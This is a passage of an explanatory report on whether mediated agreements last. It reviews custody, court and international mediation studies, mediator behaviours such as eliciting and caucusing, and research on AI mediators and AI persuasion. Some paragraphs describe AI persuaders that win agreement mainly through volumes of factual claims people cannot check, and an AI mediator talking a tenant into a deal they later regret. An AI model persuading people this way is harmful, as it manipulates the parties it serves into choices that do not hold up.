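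Some changes are still a bad sign. A few families made four or more changes, and when Emery's team left those families out, the children in the mediation group had significantly better mental health than the others. A result that depends on dropping cases is weak evidence, but it suggests that frequent upheaval may be different from an occasional adjustment. An evaluator should therefore ask both whether a change took place and whether both parties wanted it.

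### When an early advantage disappears

A larger custody trial had a less encouraging result. Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution*, followed up separating parents who had reported high levels of violence between them. They randomly assigned 67 of the 196 cases back to court, 65 to mediation by video, and 64 to shuttle mediation, in which the mediator moves between parents who stay apart.

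Parents initially felt safer in mediation than in court and were more satisfied with the process, and the court cases took three times as long to resolve. A year later, the researchers found no significant difference in satisfaction, continuing violence, conflict between the parents, parenting quality, how the children were doing, or how often the family's case went back to court. An evaluator who stopped after the first survey would have reported a clear advantage for mediation.

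The two trials may have had different results because they used different kinds of mediation. In Charlottesville, mediators met parents together as well as separately, and encouraged them to cooperate for years to come. Shuttle and video mediation kept the parents physically apart, which was sensible because more contact with a violent former partner may do harm. The size of the trials matters too. The later trial had 67 cases in its court group, so it could easily have missed a ten-point difference in returns to court. Trials as small as Emery's tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

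Adri and the Habermas Machine also deal with each person privately. Parents with a history of violence are a special group, so we can't use the trial to predict how either system's users would fare. But users who never talk to each other can't solve the problem together, and joint problem-solving was associated with better relations in Buffalo.

Private divorce mediation has produced much better figures. Meierding (1993), in *Does Mediation Work?*, surveyed former clients of a mediation centre in Ventura, California. Almost 90% of the couples who had agreed on every issue had no further court action, and satisfaction did not decline over time. Those couples had chosen mediation and settled everything, whereas Emery's families were on their way to a contested hearing. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the Ventura couples would have stayed out of court anyway.

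### Court mediation and trial in Maryland

The best long-term evidence on disputes about money and housing comes from *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, the Maryland study that used days without a mediator as its comparison. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter interviewed people just before and just after their session or trial, telephoned them again about four months later on average, and checked the court files after a year. Of the ADR (alternative dispute resolution) sessions, 88% were mediation and the rest were settlement conferences, where a lawyer may recommend terms.

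On the day, people who had gone through ADR were more likely than those who had gone through the usual court process to say that they could express themselves and that all the underlying issues had come out. In Buffalo, lasting success was more likely when respondents felt that the underlying issues had come out. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that 65% of ADR participants would call the issues fully resolved, compared with 45% of people who went through the usual process.

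The full report, Administrative Office of the Courts' *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016), found no significant effect of ADR on whether people felt the other party had listened or on how fair they thought things were, but cautions that the data set was too small to rule such effects out. Months later, ADR participants reported a greater improvement in their relationship with the other party and were more positive about how the outcome was working. A programme that asked only about fairness on the day would have missed these differences.

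The improvement in relationships was associated with taking part in ADR, but not significantly with reaching an agreement there. Some people who left without a settlement may therefore have benefited lastingly from the session. An AI mediation provider that follows up only on signed agreements would miss any such benefit, and any harm to people whose mediation failed.

#### Returning to court

Within a year, 38% of the cases were back in court. Holding other factors constant, the researchers put the chance of return at 21% for cases that had settled in ADR and 42% for the rest. Cases that ended in a judge's verdict had a 45% chance of return, compared with 26% for cases that ended in any other way. Cases that the parties had settled by themselves in the hallway did not have a significantly different chance of return from the others, but there were only 15 of them.

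We can't conclude that mediation halved the number of returns to court, because people who can agree on terms may be less likely to return anyway, and the 42% includes cases in which ADR failed. Comparing all the ADR cases with all the comparison cases would remove this selection effect.

The count also included appeals and requests to reopen the case, which are not strictly enforcement actions. Someone who has lost at trial has more reason to file these than someone who has signed a settlement.

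#### People the researchers couldn't reach

Charkoudian and colleagues tried to contact 402 people for the telephone interview and reached 166, or 41%. Attrition this high leaves a lot of room for error. If 70% of the people reached say that the outcome is working, the true figure could be anywhere from 29%, if everyone else would have said no, to 88%, if everyone else would have said yes. It is probably far from both extremes, but the survey alone can't show where it lies.

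Attrition may also have affected the two groups differently. ADR participants made up 51% of the people in the original data and 61% of those interviewed later. The court files don't have this problem, because researchers can check them without reaching anyone by telephone.

People also rated themselves more generously than the other party for following through on the outcome, with averages of 4.7 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. In Maine, the two sides' accounts of payment nearly always matched, but "following through" is vaguer than paying. A provider that asks only one party how things are going could get a very different answer depending on which one it asks.

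### How quickly opinions fade

If a group statement has a lasting result, it is a change in what people think. Researchers have measured how long such changes last after conversations with AI systems, but in experiments on persuasion and political hostility, not mediation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a policy by text with an AI or a human who was trying to change their mind. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with the policy moved on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. Five to ten months later, they surveyed 2,782 participants again.

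Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had American Democrats chat with an AI that spoke as a typical Republican, while a control group debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot. The researchers then measured how warmly the Democrats felt towards Republicans.

| Conversation | Effect at once | Later effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
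| AI persuader | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
| Human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5–10 months |
| AI speaking as a Republican | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations | 1 week |

The AI persuaders' remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the human persuaders' was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the Democrats' extra warmth disappeared within a week. When the researchers combined this experiment with an earlier one, they found a small lasting effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

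Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations, and found that people who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children about 21p more of a £1 bonus than the control group. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect. But the charity kept the money from the first day, just as a plaintiff who is paid on the spot keeps the payment.

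Changes in attitude may last longer when they take effort. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), participants argued for the side they opposed, either in writing or in a debate, and both exercises reduced polarisation at first. Two to six weeks later, only the debate still had a detectable effect on hostility towards the other side. Changes in participants' positions on the issues lasted better than changes in their feelings, though a few weeks is a much easier test than ten months.

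#### What this suggests about group statements

Tessler and colleagues interpret the narrower divisions after a Habermas Machine session as a sign that some people changed their beliefs. If the eight-point narrowing faded as quickly as the AI persuaders' effect did, only about one point would be left after ten months.

This is a rough illustration, because the two scales measure different things and the experiences also differed. Habermas Machine groups do more of the work themselves, and nobody argues for a side chosen in advance. That might make the change last longer, but nobody has checked. A council basing a policy on a group statement could ask the members again after a few months, before describing the statement as their settled view.

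#### Why persuasion is not mediation

A persuader tries to move one person towards a particular view, but people in mediation can settle without changing their minds about who was right. A landlord may still believe that the tenant ruined the carpet while paying back £50 of the deposit every month. Signed terms and payment dates, and in some courts a judgment, still apply after the feelings from the session fade. The persuasion results therefore poorly predict whether a settlement will last.

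They are more relevant to a mediator that gets agreements by persuading people. Suppose an AI mediator convinces a tenant that £300 paid over six months is a generous offer. If the tenant stops believing this after two months, they may regret the deal well before the last payment. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage over human persuaders largely to the number of factual claims it made, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A party could easily accept an AI mediator's proposal for reasons that don't hold up later.

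Calm achieved during a session may also fade. In the buyer-seller experiment, Hale and Gratch found less negative emotion just after the AI mediator's message than just before it. They took all their measurements during the session, so nobody knows whether the calm lasted beyond it.

### Following up AI-mediated agreements

No published study of an AI mediator appears to have followed up with both parties weeks or months later. The closest is a trial of Amanda, a chatbot that people used to talk through a conflict with their partner. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* reports that 130 people talked to Amanda while 128 did a writing exercise in which they looked at the conflict as a neutral third party would. Two weeks later, 93% of the participants answered another survey. Amanda did about as well as the writing exercise.

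Amanda is not an AI mediator, because only one partner took part. The other partner might have noticed no improvement, and in Buffalo the complainants' later reports depended on how the respondent had felt. The trial does show that people will answer a follow-up about a private conflict, at least when it comes two weeks later.

An AI mediation provider could test the link between early and lasting success, and it already has most of the data, including how each party rated the proposal on the day. Three months and a year later, it could ask both parties whether each side had done what it promised, whether they had agreed to change the terms, and whether new problems had come up. Detecting a correlation of .2 with 80% power takes about 194 disputes with complete answers. If the provider got complete answers for only 41% of its disputes, the rate at which the Maryland researchers reached people,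 it would need to start with about 470.

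## Which mediator behaviours go with lasting agreement

A provider that follows up on its agreements and finds that many have failed will want to know what the mediator should do differently. Researchers have studied this for human mediation by recording what mediators do and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about a £900 deposit. Researchers use "eliciting" to mean asking both parties for solutions, summarising their ideas and checking how each party reacts. Offering means giving the mediator's own opinions, solutions or legal assessments, such as a guess at what a judge would award. Reflecting means restating the feelings and interests a party has expressed, such as the tenant's feeling of being accused of lying. The mediator can also press the parties to accept a deal, or talk to each of them separately in a caucus. Most mediators combine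 several of these behaviours in one session.

### A review of 47 studies

*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) presents a review of the evidence by an American Bar Association task force. The members started with 91 articles and kept 47 studies that linked something a mediator did to a result. The studies spanned four decades and covered disputes including divorces, small claims, strikes and international conflicts. In all of them the parties met the mediator in person, not by telephone or online.

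The task force sorted mediators' behaviour into seven groups:

1. pressing or directing the parties
2. offering recommendations, suggestions, evaluations or opinions
3. eliciting the parties' own solutions
4. addressing emotions, relationships or hostility
5. building trust, showing empathy, structuring the agenda and otherwise managing the process
6. holding caucuses before the mediation
7. holding caucuses during the mediation

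It sorted the results into three groups: settlement and related outcomes, the parties' perceptions and relationships, and lawyers' perceptions. Only four studies covered lawyers' perceptions. For the other two groups, the table shows how many studies reported each kind of result. The same study can count more than once within a row, because many researchers measured several things and got different answers.

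| Behaviour | Settlement and related outcomes: worse / no effect / better | Parties' perceptions and relationships: worse / no effect / better |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing or directing | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Recommending a particular settlement | 0 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 1 |
| Suggesting possible options | 1 / 5 / 7 | 3 / 6 / 4 |
| Offering evaluations or opinions | 1 / 12 / 8 | 3 / 3 / 2 |
| Eliciting | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
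| Addressing emotions or relationships | 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 8 |
| Trying to control hostility | 2 / 2 / 2 | not studied |
| Building trust, empathy or praise | 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
| Structuring the agenda | 1 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Other ways of managing the process | 5 / 5 / 5 | 1 / 4 / 5 |
| Caucuses before mediation | 1 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 2 |
| Caucuses during mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |

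No group of behaviours had uniform effects. Wissler concludes that four kinds of behaviour have more potential for good than for harm, on both settlement and the parties' perceptions:

- eliciting the parties' suggestions or solutions
- giving more attention to their emotions, their relationship and the sources of the conflict
- building trust, showing empathy or praising the parties, and structuring the agenda
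- holding caucuses before the mediation to establish trust

Eliciting is the only behaviour for which no study reported a negative effect, but only five studies examined it. *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?* (Wissler and Weiner, 2017) warns against claiming that research shows any technique to be "best practice". It also points out that the task force weighted all studies equally, regardless of their rigour.

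The large number of "no effect" results is consistent with small real effects. If eliciting helps a little and each study has an even chance of detecting this, about half of the studies would report no effect. If eliciting did nothing, a study using the usual 5% threshold would report a benefit only about one time in 40. Four of the five studies of eliciting found more settlement and none found less, which is fairly good evidence that eliciting and settlement go together. Studies of pressing found significant effects in both directions, so its effect probably depends on the dispute.

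Most of the studies measured outcomes by the end of the session, and only a few followed agreements for longer. In Buffalo, one of those few, some mediators focused on helping the parties solve future problems and others on getting an agreement. Respondents who had the first kind were more likely to report a better relationship months later, but complainants reported no difference. Compliance and the number of new problems did not depend on the mediator's focus. In a 1994 study of very bitter divorces, Kressel and colleagues compared mediators who investigated the sources of the conflict with mediators who concentrated on settling. The first group settled more cases, and fewer of their cases went back to court.

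### The mixed findings on pressing, offering and caucusing

#### Pressing

Outside wars and crises, where mediators may be able to promise resources as well as argue, pressing the parties has its best record in disputes between employers and unions, but even there the results conflict. In one study, discussing the costs of continued disagreement was associated with less settlement in union negotiators' reports and more in management's.

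The parties' hostility may explain some of this. Lim and Carnevale, who studied mediators in many settings, found that pressing the parties went with more settlement when hostility was high and less when it was low. Two neighbours who refuse to compromise may need a push that they might resent if they were already close to a deal.

Parties rarely like pressure from a mediator. The one study with a favourable result used a simulated quarrel between roommates. People rated more controlling mediators as more competent, but nobody had to live with the terms.

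#### Offering

When mediators in four courts gave their view of what a case was worth, settlement was more likely in one court, less likely in another and unaffected in the other two.

Reactions to a mediator's evaluation can also depend on who hears it. In workplace discrimination cases, complainants rated mediators who evaluated the case somewhat lower on every question than mediators who only helped the parties talk. Employers' ratings mostly didn't differ. The gaps were at most nine percentage points, and the researchers reported no significance tests, so this is only suggestive. Lawyers tend to be neutral or favourable towards evaluation, which is another reason not to survey them in place of their clients.

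What the mediator offers matters too. In one study of civil cases, people thought the process was fairer when the mediator evaluated the merits of the case for them, but less fair when the mediator recommended a particular settlement. People might therefore react differently to an AI mediator that explains the strengths of each side's case than to one that names a figure.

#### Caucusing

Whether caucuses help seems to depend on their timing and purpose. Two studies found that when mediators met each party separately beforehand to build trust, settlement was more likely and the parties had less conflict afterwards. When mediators used these early meetings to get the parties to accept proposals, settlement was no more likely in one study and less likely in the other. The evidence on remaining conflict is weak because the mediators rated it themselves.

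Caucuses during mediation were associated with more settlements in labour disputes but not in other disputes. They mostly had no effect or a negative effect on the parties' perceptions and relationships.

These findings are relevant to a system like Adri, which starts with a private chat and then makes a proposal. The chat resembles the more successful kind of early caucus if it is used to understand the party, but is closer to the less successful kind if it is used to make the party more willing to accept a particular number.

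### How observers coded mediation in Maryland

The most detailed evidence on lasting agreement comes from the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016). It is part of the same research programme as the Maryland comparison of mediation and trial, but it examines what happened during the sessions. The researchers observed 116 cases with 269 participants, including supporters such as a partner or parent. About 70% were contract cases, and the police had been called at some point in 22%. Sessions lasted 53 minutes on average. Some were settlement conferences rather than mediations, and the researchers analysed both types together.

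They collected the data in five steps:

1. Participants answered a survey before the session, partly about how they felt about mediation and the other party.
2. During the session, one observer coded what the mediator did and another coded what the participants did.
3. Participants answered a second survey when their court business that day was over.
4. Researchers telephoned them again, on average 4.3 months later.
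5. After 12 months, researchers checked the court records to see whether the parties had needed the court to step in again.

The first observer used 16 categories for the mediator. Asking the landlord "What would you be willing to pay back?" counted as asking for a solution, while "How about £500?" counted as suggesting one. The observers trained until they agreed at least 80% of the time on each category's share of the total. They recorded only the type of behaviour, so a clumsy or mistaken reflection of someone's feelings counted the same as a perceptive one.

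The researchers then worked out what share of each mediator's behaviour fell into each category. On average, summarising solutions made up 15%, giving opinions 14%, asking for solutions 9%, promoting the mediator's own solutions 6%, and behaviour about feelings only 3%.

Finally, the researchers used factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to rise and fall together. It produced three groups, which match eliciting, reflecting and offering. Every session got a score on all three, so these are not three types of mediator. The researchers measured caucusing separately, as a percentage of the session's time.

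### Results on the day and a year later

For each result, the researchers used regression to estimate the link with each behaviour while holding other things constant, such as the type of case, whether the police had been called, and the participants' attitudes beforehand. The statistically significant links were these:

| More of this | On the day | About four months later | Court records at 12 months |
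|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | More agreements. The parties understood each other better and felt in control together. They felt less controlled and pressed by the mediator, and more often said the other party took responsibility. | More people said they had changed their approach to conflict. | Fewer enforcement actions |
| Reflecting | People more often said the other party took responsibility, and felt more able to talk and make a difference. | None | None |
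| Offering | None | People were less satisfied with the outcome, thought it was working less well, and were less likely to recommend the process. Fewer had changed their approach to conflict. | None |
| Time in caucus | People felt more controlled and pressed by the mediator, more powerless, and less satisfied with the process and outcome. | People were less considerate of the other party and felt less able to talk to them. | More enforcement actions |

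Eliciting was the only behaviour significantly linked to reaching an agreement. More time in caucus was not linked to more agreements, and the estimate pointed towards fewer.

The survey on the day showed no problem with mediators offering solutions, but months later, people whose mediators had done more of it were less happy with how things had turned out. One possible reason is that a solution can sound sensible when a confident mediator proposes it and then fit badly with the parties' lives, because the mediator lacks details they know, such as whether the tenant usually pays the landlord on time.

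This comparison has two problems. The researchers reran the factor analysis for the people they reached by telephone, and this time the offering factor included legal assessments, and mediators scored higher on it if they asked for solutions less often. The later dissatisfaction might therefore reflect too little eliciting as much as too much offering. Wissler also notes that the telephone questions covered outcomes that a judge had decided. About half of the cases had not settled in the session, so some people were rating a verdict.

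The estimates for eliciting and offering also differ less in size than they appear to in the table. On the combined score for how well the outcome was going, they were +0.40 for eliciting and −0.42 for offering, but only the estimate for offering passed the threshold for significance.

People whose mediator had handled more cases in the past year were less likely to say in the first survey that they and the other party had understood each other, but their cases were also less likely to return to court later. A court that chose its mediators by that survey alone might drop some whose agreements are most likely to last.

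### Working out the odds of a return to court

The researchers estimated the chance of an enforcement action with logistic regression. If *p* is the chance that a case returns, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The model adds up the influence of each factor on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a factor, such as time in caucus, and each *b* is its coefficient. When one factor changes and the rest stay the same, the odds are multiplied by e^(b × change).

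For time in caucus, the coefficient was 5.80. The model measures this time as a share from 0 to 1, so a full unit would mean going from no caucus at all to nothing but caucus. That would multiply the odds by about 330, a meaningless figure, because no session in the data spent more than 71% of its time in caucus. Ten percentage points is a more realistic change:

e^(5.80 × 0.10) = e^0.58 ≈ 1.8

For eliciting, the coefficient was −1.05, so a score one unit higher gives:

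e^(−1.05) ≈ 0.35

The eliciting score comes from the factor analysis, so its units aren't percentages. Such scores are normally scaled so that one unit is about one standard deviation. On that scale, a mediator one unit above average would score higher on eliciting than roughly five in six other mediators.

Multiplying the odds by 1.8 doesn't multiply the chance by 1.8. Among the people the researchers reached by telephone, 35% had a case that returned to court, which makes a reasonable starting point:

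| Change in the session | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval | A 35% chance of return becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more percentage points of time in caucus | 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.8 | 49% |
| One unit more eliciting | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.87 | 16% |

The intervals are wide. With a one-unit increase in eliciting, the chance of return could fall from 35% to anywhere between 7% and 32%.

The caucus estimate is hard to take literally. In an average session, ten percentage points is about five minutes, and that much more private conversation seems unlikely by itself to raise the chance of an enforcement action from 35% to 49%.

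The coefficient for offering was 0.01, which multiplies the odds by almost exactly 1. But the confidence interval runs from about half the odds to nearly double, so the study can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

### How much the sample can support

The model of enforcement actions used 97 cases and 21 factors. If about 35% of those cases returned to court, there were about 34 returns, or fewer than two per factor. A common rule of thumb is at least ten per factor. With so few, logistic regression tends to exaggerate its coefficients, and different outcomes in a few cases could change them substantially.

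The estimate for caucus time may also depend heavily on a few sessions. Caucus time averaged 8% of the session with a standard deviation of 19 points, which suggests that most sessions had little or none and a few had a lot.

The survey results are weaker for other reasons. The researchers reached only 114 of the 269 participants by telephone. People who felt the mediator had listened were easier to reach, and those who had gained confidence in their ability to talk and make a difference were harder. Participants in the same session also shared a mediator, so their answers provide less information than the same number of answers from separate sessions.

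The researchers tested three groups of behaviour and caucus time against 18 outcomes, which makes 72 tests. If none of these were related to the outcomes, about four tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The researchers found 15 significant results, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could easily explain a few, and nobody can tell which ones.

### Whether the behaviour caused the result

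The Maryland mediators chose when to elicit and when to caucus as the session went along, partly in response to the participants, rather than being assigned a behaviour at random. To conclude that a behaviour caused a result, Wissler requires that the two be associated, that the behaviour come first, and that the researcher be able to rule out other explanations.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for caucusing. When two people are shouting at each other, a mediator may separate them. If their agreement later fails, the cause may be the hostility that led to the caucus. The Buffalo researchers found that caucuses were more common in difficult cases. The Maryland researchers tried to adjust for this by including earlier calls to the police, attitudes before the session and insults during it, and they argue that caucusing still went with bad results. But a mediator sees much that they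 didn't measure, such as whether a party has stopped making eye contact or seems unable to pay.

The same problem affects findings about pressure from mediators. In a study of community mediation, more pressure went with fewer settlements, but the researchers suspected that stubborn parties had caused both. The problem can also make a behaviour look better than it is. One mediator in employment cases sometimes proposed a settlement for both sides to answer confidentially, and cases with a proposal settled more often. But the mediator made no proposal when the parties were very far apart, so the cases without one included some of those least likely to settle.

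Eliciting may not fully meet the second condition, that the behaviour must come before the agreement. In the Maryland coding, summarising solutions included summarising what the parties had already agreed and handing them the written agreement. Checking reactions included asking whether the agreed terms would take care of the situation. A mediator whose parties have just settled will naturally do more of both. Some of the link between eliciting and agreement may therefore arise because reaching agreement leads mediators to do things that the observers coded as eliciting.

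This affects the result for enforcement actions less, because that model controlled for whether the parties had agreed. Cases in which the mediator elicited more were less likely to return to court than similar cases with the same result on the day. The link is also plausible, because asking the parties for solutions invites them to work on the problem together, and joint problem-solving was associated with better relations in Buffalo. But parties who are already cooperative will suggest more solutions for the mediator to summarise, and may also be more likely to keep their promises.

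### A partial check in the family courts

The same research programme also studied custody disputes between parents, which provides some check on these results. The Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation* reports that observers coded 135 cases with 270 participants in three counties, using 35 behaviours for mediators and participants. Factor analysis of the custody data gave four groups: eliciting, reflecting, telling and directing. Eliciting and reflecting were similar to those in the district courts, and telling was close to offering. Directing covered enforcing rules of conduct, explaining one parent to the other and advocating one parent's ideas.

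Combining the Judiciary's summary with Wissler's account of the full study gives this comparison:

| Behaviour and result | District courts | Family courts |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting and agreement | More agreements | More agreements |
| Eliciting and mutual understanding | Better | Better |
| Eliciting and later court action | Fewer enforcement actions | No link with adversarial motions |
| Reflecting and agreement | No significant link | Fewer agreements |
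| Offering or telling, and later satisfaction | Lower | No significant link |
| Caucus time and feeling controlled by the mediator | More | Less |
| Caucus time and later court action | More enforcement actions | No link with adversarial motions |

The family study confirmed that eliciting is linked with agreement and mutual understanding, but it didn't confirm either of the earlier findings about returns to court. It doesn't refute those findings, because the two studies counted different things and parents have more reasons to return to court than someone who is owed money. The family study counted adversarial motions, which are hostile requests to the court that may or may not be about carrying out the agreement.

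Parents who spent more time in caucus, meeting the mediator without the other parent, were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe they could work with the other parent. An evaluator who asked only about the mediator would have recommended more caucuses. This is a risk with AI mediators that talk to each party privately, because a user can find the software attentive and fair while losing faith in the other person.

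In the family courts, reflecting went with fewer agreements, but those agreements were more personalised, and six months later the parents were more able to work together. A programme that judged its mediators by settlement rate would discourage reflecting, even though it may help parents for years. When mediators combined reflecting with eliciting, parents were more likely to reach a personalised agreement and to feel better able to work together.

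Directing was associated with the worst outcomes. The more mediators directed, the less parents felt listened to and respected, and the more adversarial motions they later filed. The Maryland Judiciary reports the link with motions at 12 months after the mediation, and Wissler's review reports it at six. Here too, the cause could run the other way, since mediators have more reason to enforce rules of conduct when parents keep insulting each other.

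The two studies aren't fully independent, because Lorig Charkoudian, who directed a community mediation organisation, led both. A replication by people with no stake in how mediators work would be more convincing than a third study from the same programme.

### Testing behaviours by random assignment

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of a behaviour from the effect of the kind of case that prompts it, but this is difficult with human mediators. As Wissler explains, a person can hardly follow a script regardless of what the parties say and still conduct a meaningful mediation. Researchers could train one group of mediators to elicit and another to offer, but the groups would differ in other ways, and individual mediators would return to old habits.

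An AI mediator makes the experiment much easier. A provider could run the same model with two sets of instructions and randomly assign each dispute to one of them. One version would ask both parties for solutions before suggesting anything, and the other would make a proposal as soon as it had heard from them. Google DeepMind's charity experiment already randomised instructions in this way, but it only measured what happened within the hour.

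Durability would take longer to test and need more disputes. Suppose that 35% of agreements reached with the proposing version lead to an enforcement action within a year, and that the provider wants to detect a fall to 25%. The formula used earlier for impasse rates gives:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.10)² ≈ 326

The provider would need about 326 agreements from each version. As in the evaluation of the California pilot programmes, it should also count every dispute assigned to each version, including those that never settled.

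Different instructions don't guarantee different behaviour. A model instructed to elicit solutions may include its own proposal in a question to the tenant, such as "Would you consider £500?" Observers would need to code what each version wrote before attributing the result to eliciting.

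## When a mediator's pressure brings quick agreement that fails

Most studies of pressure from mediators in court mediation stop at the end of the session, so they can't show whether the agreements last. Political scientists have studied this question more directly in wars and international crises. New fighting between two countries goes on the public record, so researchers can follow an agreement for decades without interviewing anyone. Countries also have no court that can force the other side to comply, so an agreement tends to last only while both sides prefer it to fighting.

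### Three styles of mediation

Researchers usually distinguish three styles of mediation. In facilitation, the mediator hosts talks and carries messages between the sides. In formulation, the mediator also proposes terms, which is close to offering. In manipulation, the mediator uses rewards or threats, such as aid, sanctions or air strikes. Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, calls this "leverage". Leverage goes further than pressing in a courthouse, because it changes what a party stands to gain or lose. The same mediator can use all three styles.

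Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared the styles in crises between states from 1918 to 2001, using the International Crisis Behavior project's database. They looked at whether the parties reached a formal agreement, whether mediation helped end the crisis, and whether tension stayed lower afterwards, which the database defines as no new crisis between the same adversaries within five years.

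| Style | What the mediator does | Outcomes on which it had the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Hosts talks, carries messages | Lasting reduction in tension |
| Formulation | Proposes terms | None |
| Manipulation | Uses rewards and threats | Formal agreement, and ending the crisis |

Manipulation was the most effective of these mediators' styles by settlement rate, but facilitation had the best results after five years. Beardsley and colleagues recommend a balance of styles.

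A literature summary from EBA (2017), a Swedish government committee that evaluates foreign aid, describes a similar pattern across many studies. Coercive mediation brings faster agreements and less violence, though some researchers find that the peace is less durable. Less coercive mediation seems to produce longer-lasting agreements and more satisfied parties.

### How the pressure wears off

Beardsley (2008) explains in *Agreement without peace* why mediation might have opposite effects in the short and long run. At first, a mediator helps the parties find a deal they can accept. But the mediator may also give them temporary reasons to accept it, and when those reasons disappear, the deal can be less durable than one the parties would have reached on their own.

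Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100 points. Country A expects a war to win it 60 points' worth of land but cause it 10 points of losses, so it won't accept less than 50. Country B expects to win 65 with the same losses, so it won't accept less than 55. Together they need at least 105 points, so no division satisfies both.

1. A mediator promises A aid worth 10 points for as long as it keeps the peace.
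2. A accepts 45 points of land, because 45 + 10 = 55, which is better than the 50 it expects from a war. B gets the 55 it wanted, and both sign.
3. A few years later, the mediator's government has other priorities and cuts the aid to 2 points.
4. A now gets 45 + 2 = 47 from the agreement and still expects 50 from a war. It demands new terms or starts fighting.

In general, a side keeps to the agreement while:

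value of its terms + value of outside rewards and threats ≥ expected gain from fighting − cost of fighting

The right-hand side can also change. If A rearms and expects to win 70 points, it will want at least 60, and even an agreement reached without a mediator could fail. But an agreement that needed outside help from the start has no surplus to make up for a reduction in that help.

The example also shows that a quick agreement can keep the parties from correcting mistaken expectations. A and B can't both be right about how a war would go. If they had kept fighting or bargaining, one of them would probably have lowered its expectations, and they could have found terms that needed no aid. Werner and Yuen's study of how long ceasefires last, *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), is consistent with this. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently gone one way, which makes it clearer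 what terms each side can expect. Ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail.

Other researchers had emphasised the strength of an agreement, including how well it provides for monitoring and penalties. Werner and Yuen accept that these provisions help, but argue that they are often not enough when one side believes it could get better terms by fighting again.

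Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) tested the argument on crises since 1918. Nearly half ended in some kind of agreement. Of those, 52% recurred, compared with 50% of the crises that ended without one, so an agreement was almost no indication that the conflict was over. The benefit of mediation lasted about four and a half years. Beardsley blames the fading of leverage rather than leverage itself, which suggests that a mediator who could keep up the pressure would have less of this problem.

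### Rwanda, Bosnia and Aceh

In 1993, outside governments pressed the parties to Rwanda's civil war into signing the Arusha Accords and promised a peacekeeping force to protect the agreement. The mediators' involvement then declined, and the force was slow to arrive and weaker than expected. Hutu extremists carried out the genocide of 1994. Beardsley considers Rwanda perhaps the most dramatic example of too much short-term leverage. But the mediators had also excluded the extremists, who were the people most able to wreck the agreement, and a single case can't show which mistake mattered more.

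Pressure had a better result in Bosnia, where earlier mediators had lacked the leverage to stop the war. In 1995, after NATO had bombed Serbian positions, the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke negotiated the Dayton Accords, and the killing stopped. Eighteen years later, Beardsley still saw a real risk of renewed ethnic conflict, but thought that stopping the bloodshed could well have been worth that risk.

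Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, had no money or troops to offer when he mediated between Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement. The two sides still reached an agreement that made the rebels a legitimate political actor. But the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had already made both sides more willing to make peace. Mediation without leverage works well when the parties want to settle, but may achieve little otherwise.

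Beardsley concludes from these cases that, as a rule of thumb, mediators should reserve leverage for stopping mass killing that is happening or about to happen. Peacekeepers can maintain the pressure afterwards, but few countries are willing to pay for them indefinitely. Political and economic reforms may last longer if they give the parties their own reasons to keep the peace.

### Whether mediators get the hardest conflicts

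In a ten-year comparison in *The mediation dilemma*, 34% of mediated conflicts relapsed, compared with 21% of unmediated ones. Mediation may not be the cause, since governments may send mediators, especially powerful ones, to conflicts that were likely to restart anyway.

The selection effect can also make mediation look more effective than it is, if a comparison ignores how ready the parties already were to settle. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, found that mediation tends to happen either when the dispute is manageable enough for success to be likely, or when a party has another motive, such as stalling for time. Egypt and Israel had learned from five earlier wars how destructive war was, and Egypt's president had visited Jerusalem in 1977, the year before the Camp David Accords. President Carter gets much of the credit for the accords, but these earlier events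 also made agreement more likely.

Several mediators failed to settle the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002 before South Africa helped the parties reach an agreement. Those failures could make the mediators look worse than they were, because seven states and multiple rebel groups were involved, and some of them may have had no interest in peace.

Beardsley addressed this with statistical models that estimate both which crises get mediation and how they turn out. With selection taken into account, mediation did help parties reach peaceful outcomes. It worked best when the most resourceful mediators used every tactic and the parties weren't merely stalling. This is a reason to take the benefits of pressure seriously, at least for ending a crisis.

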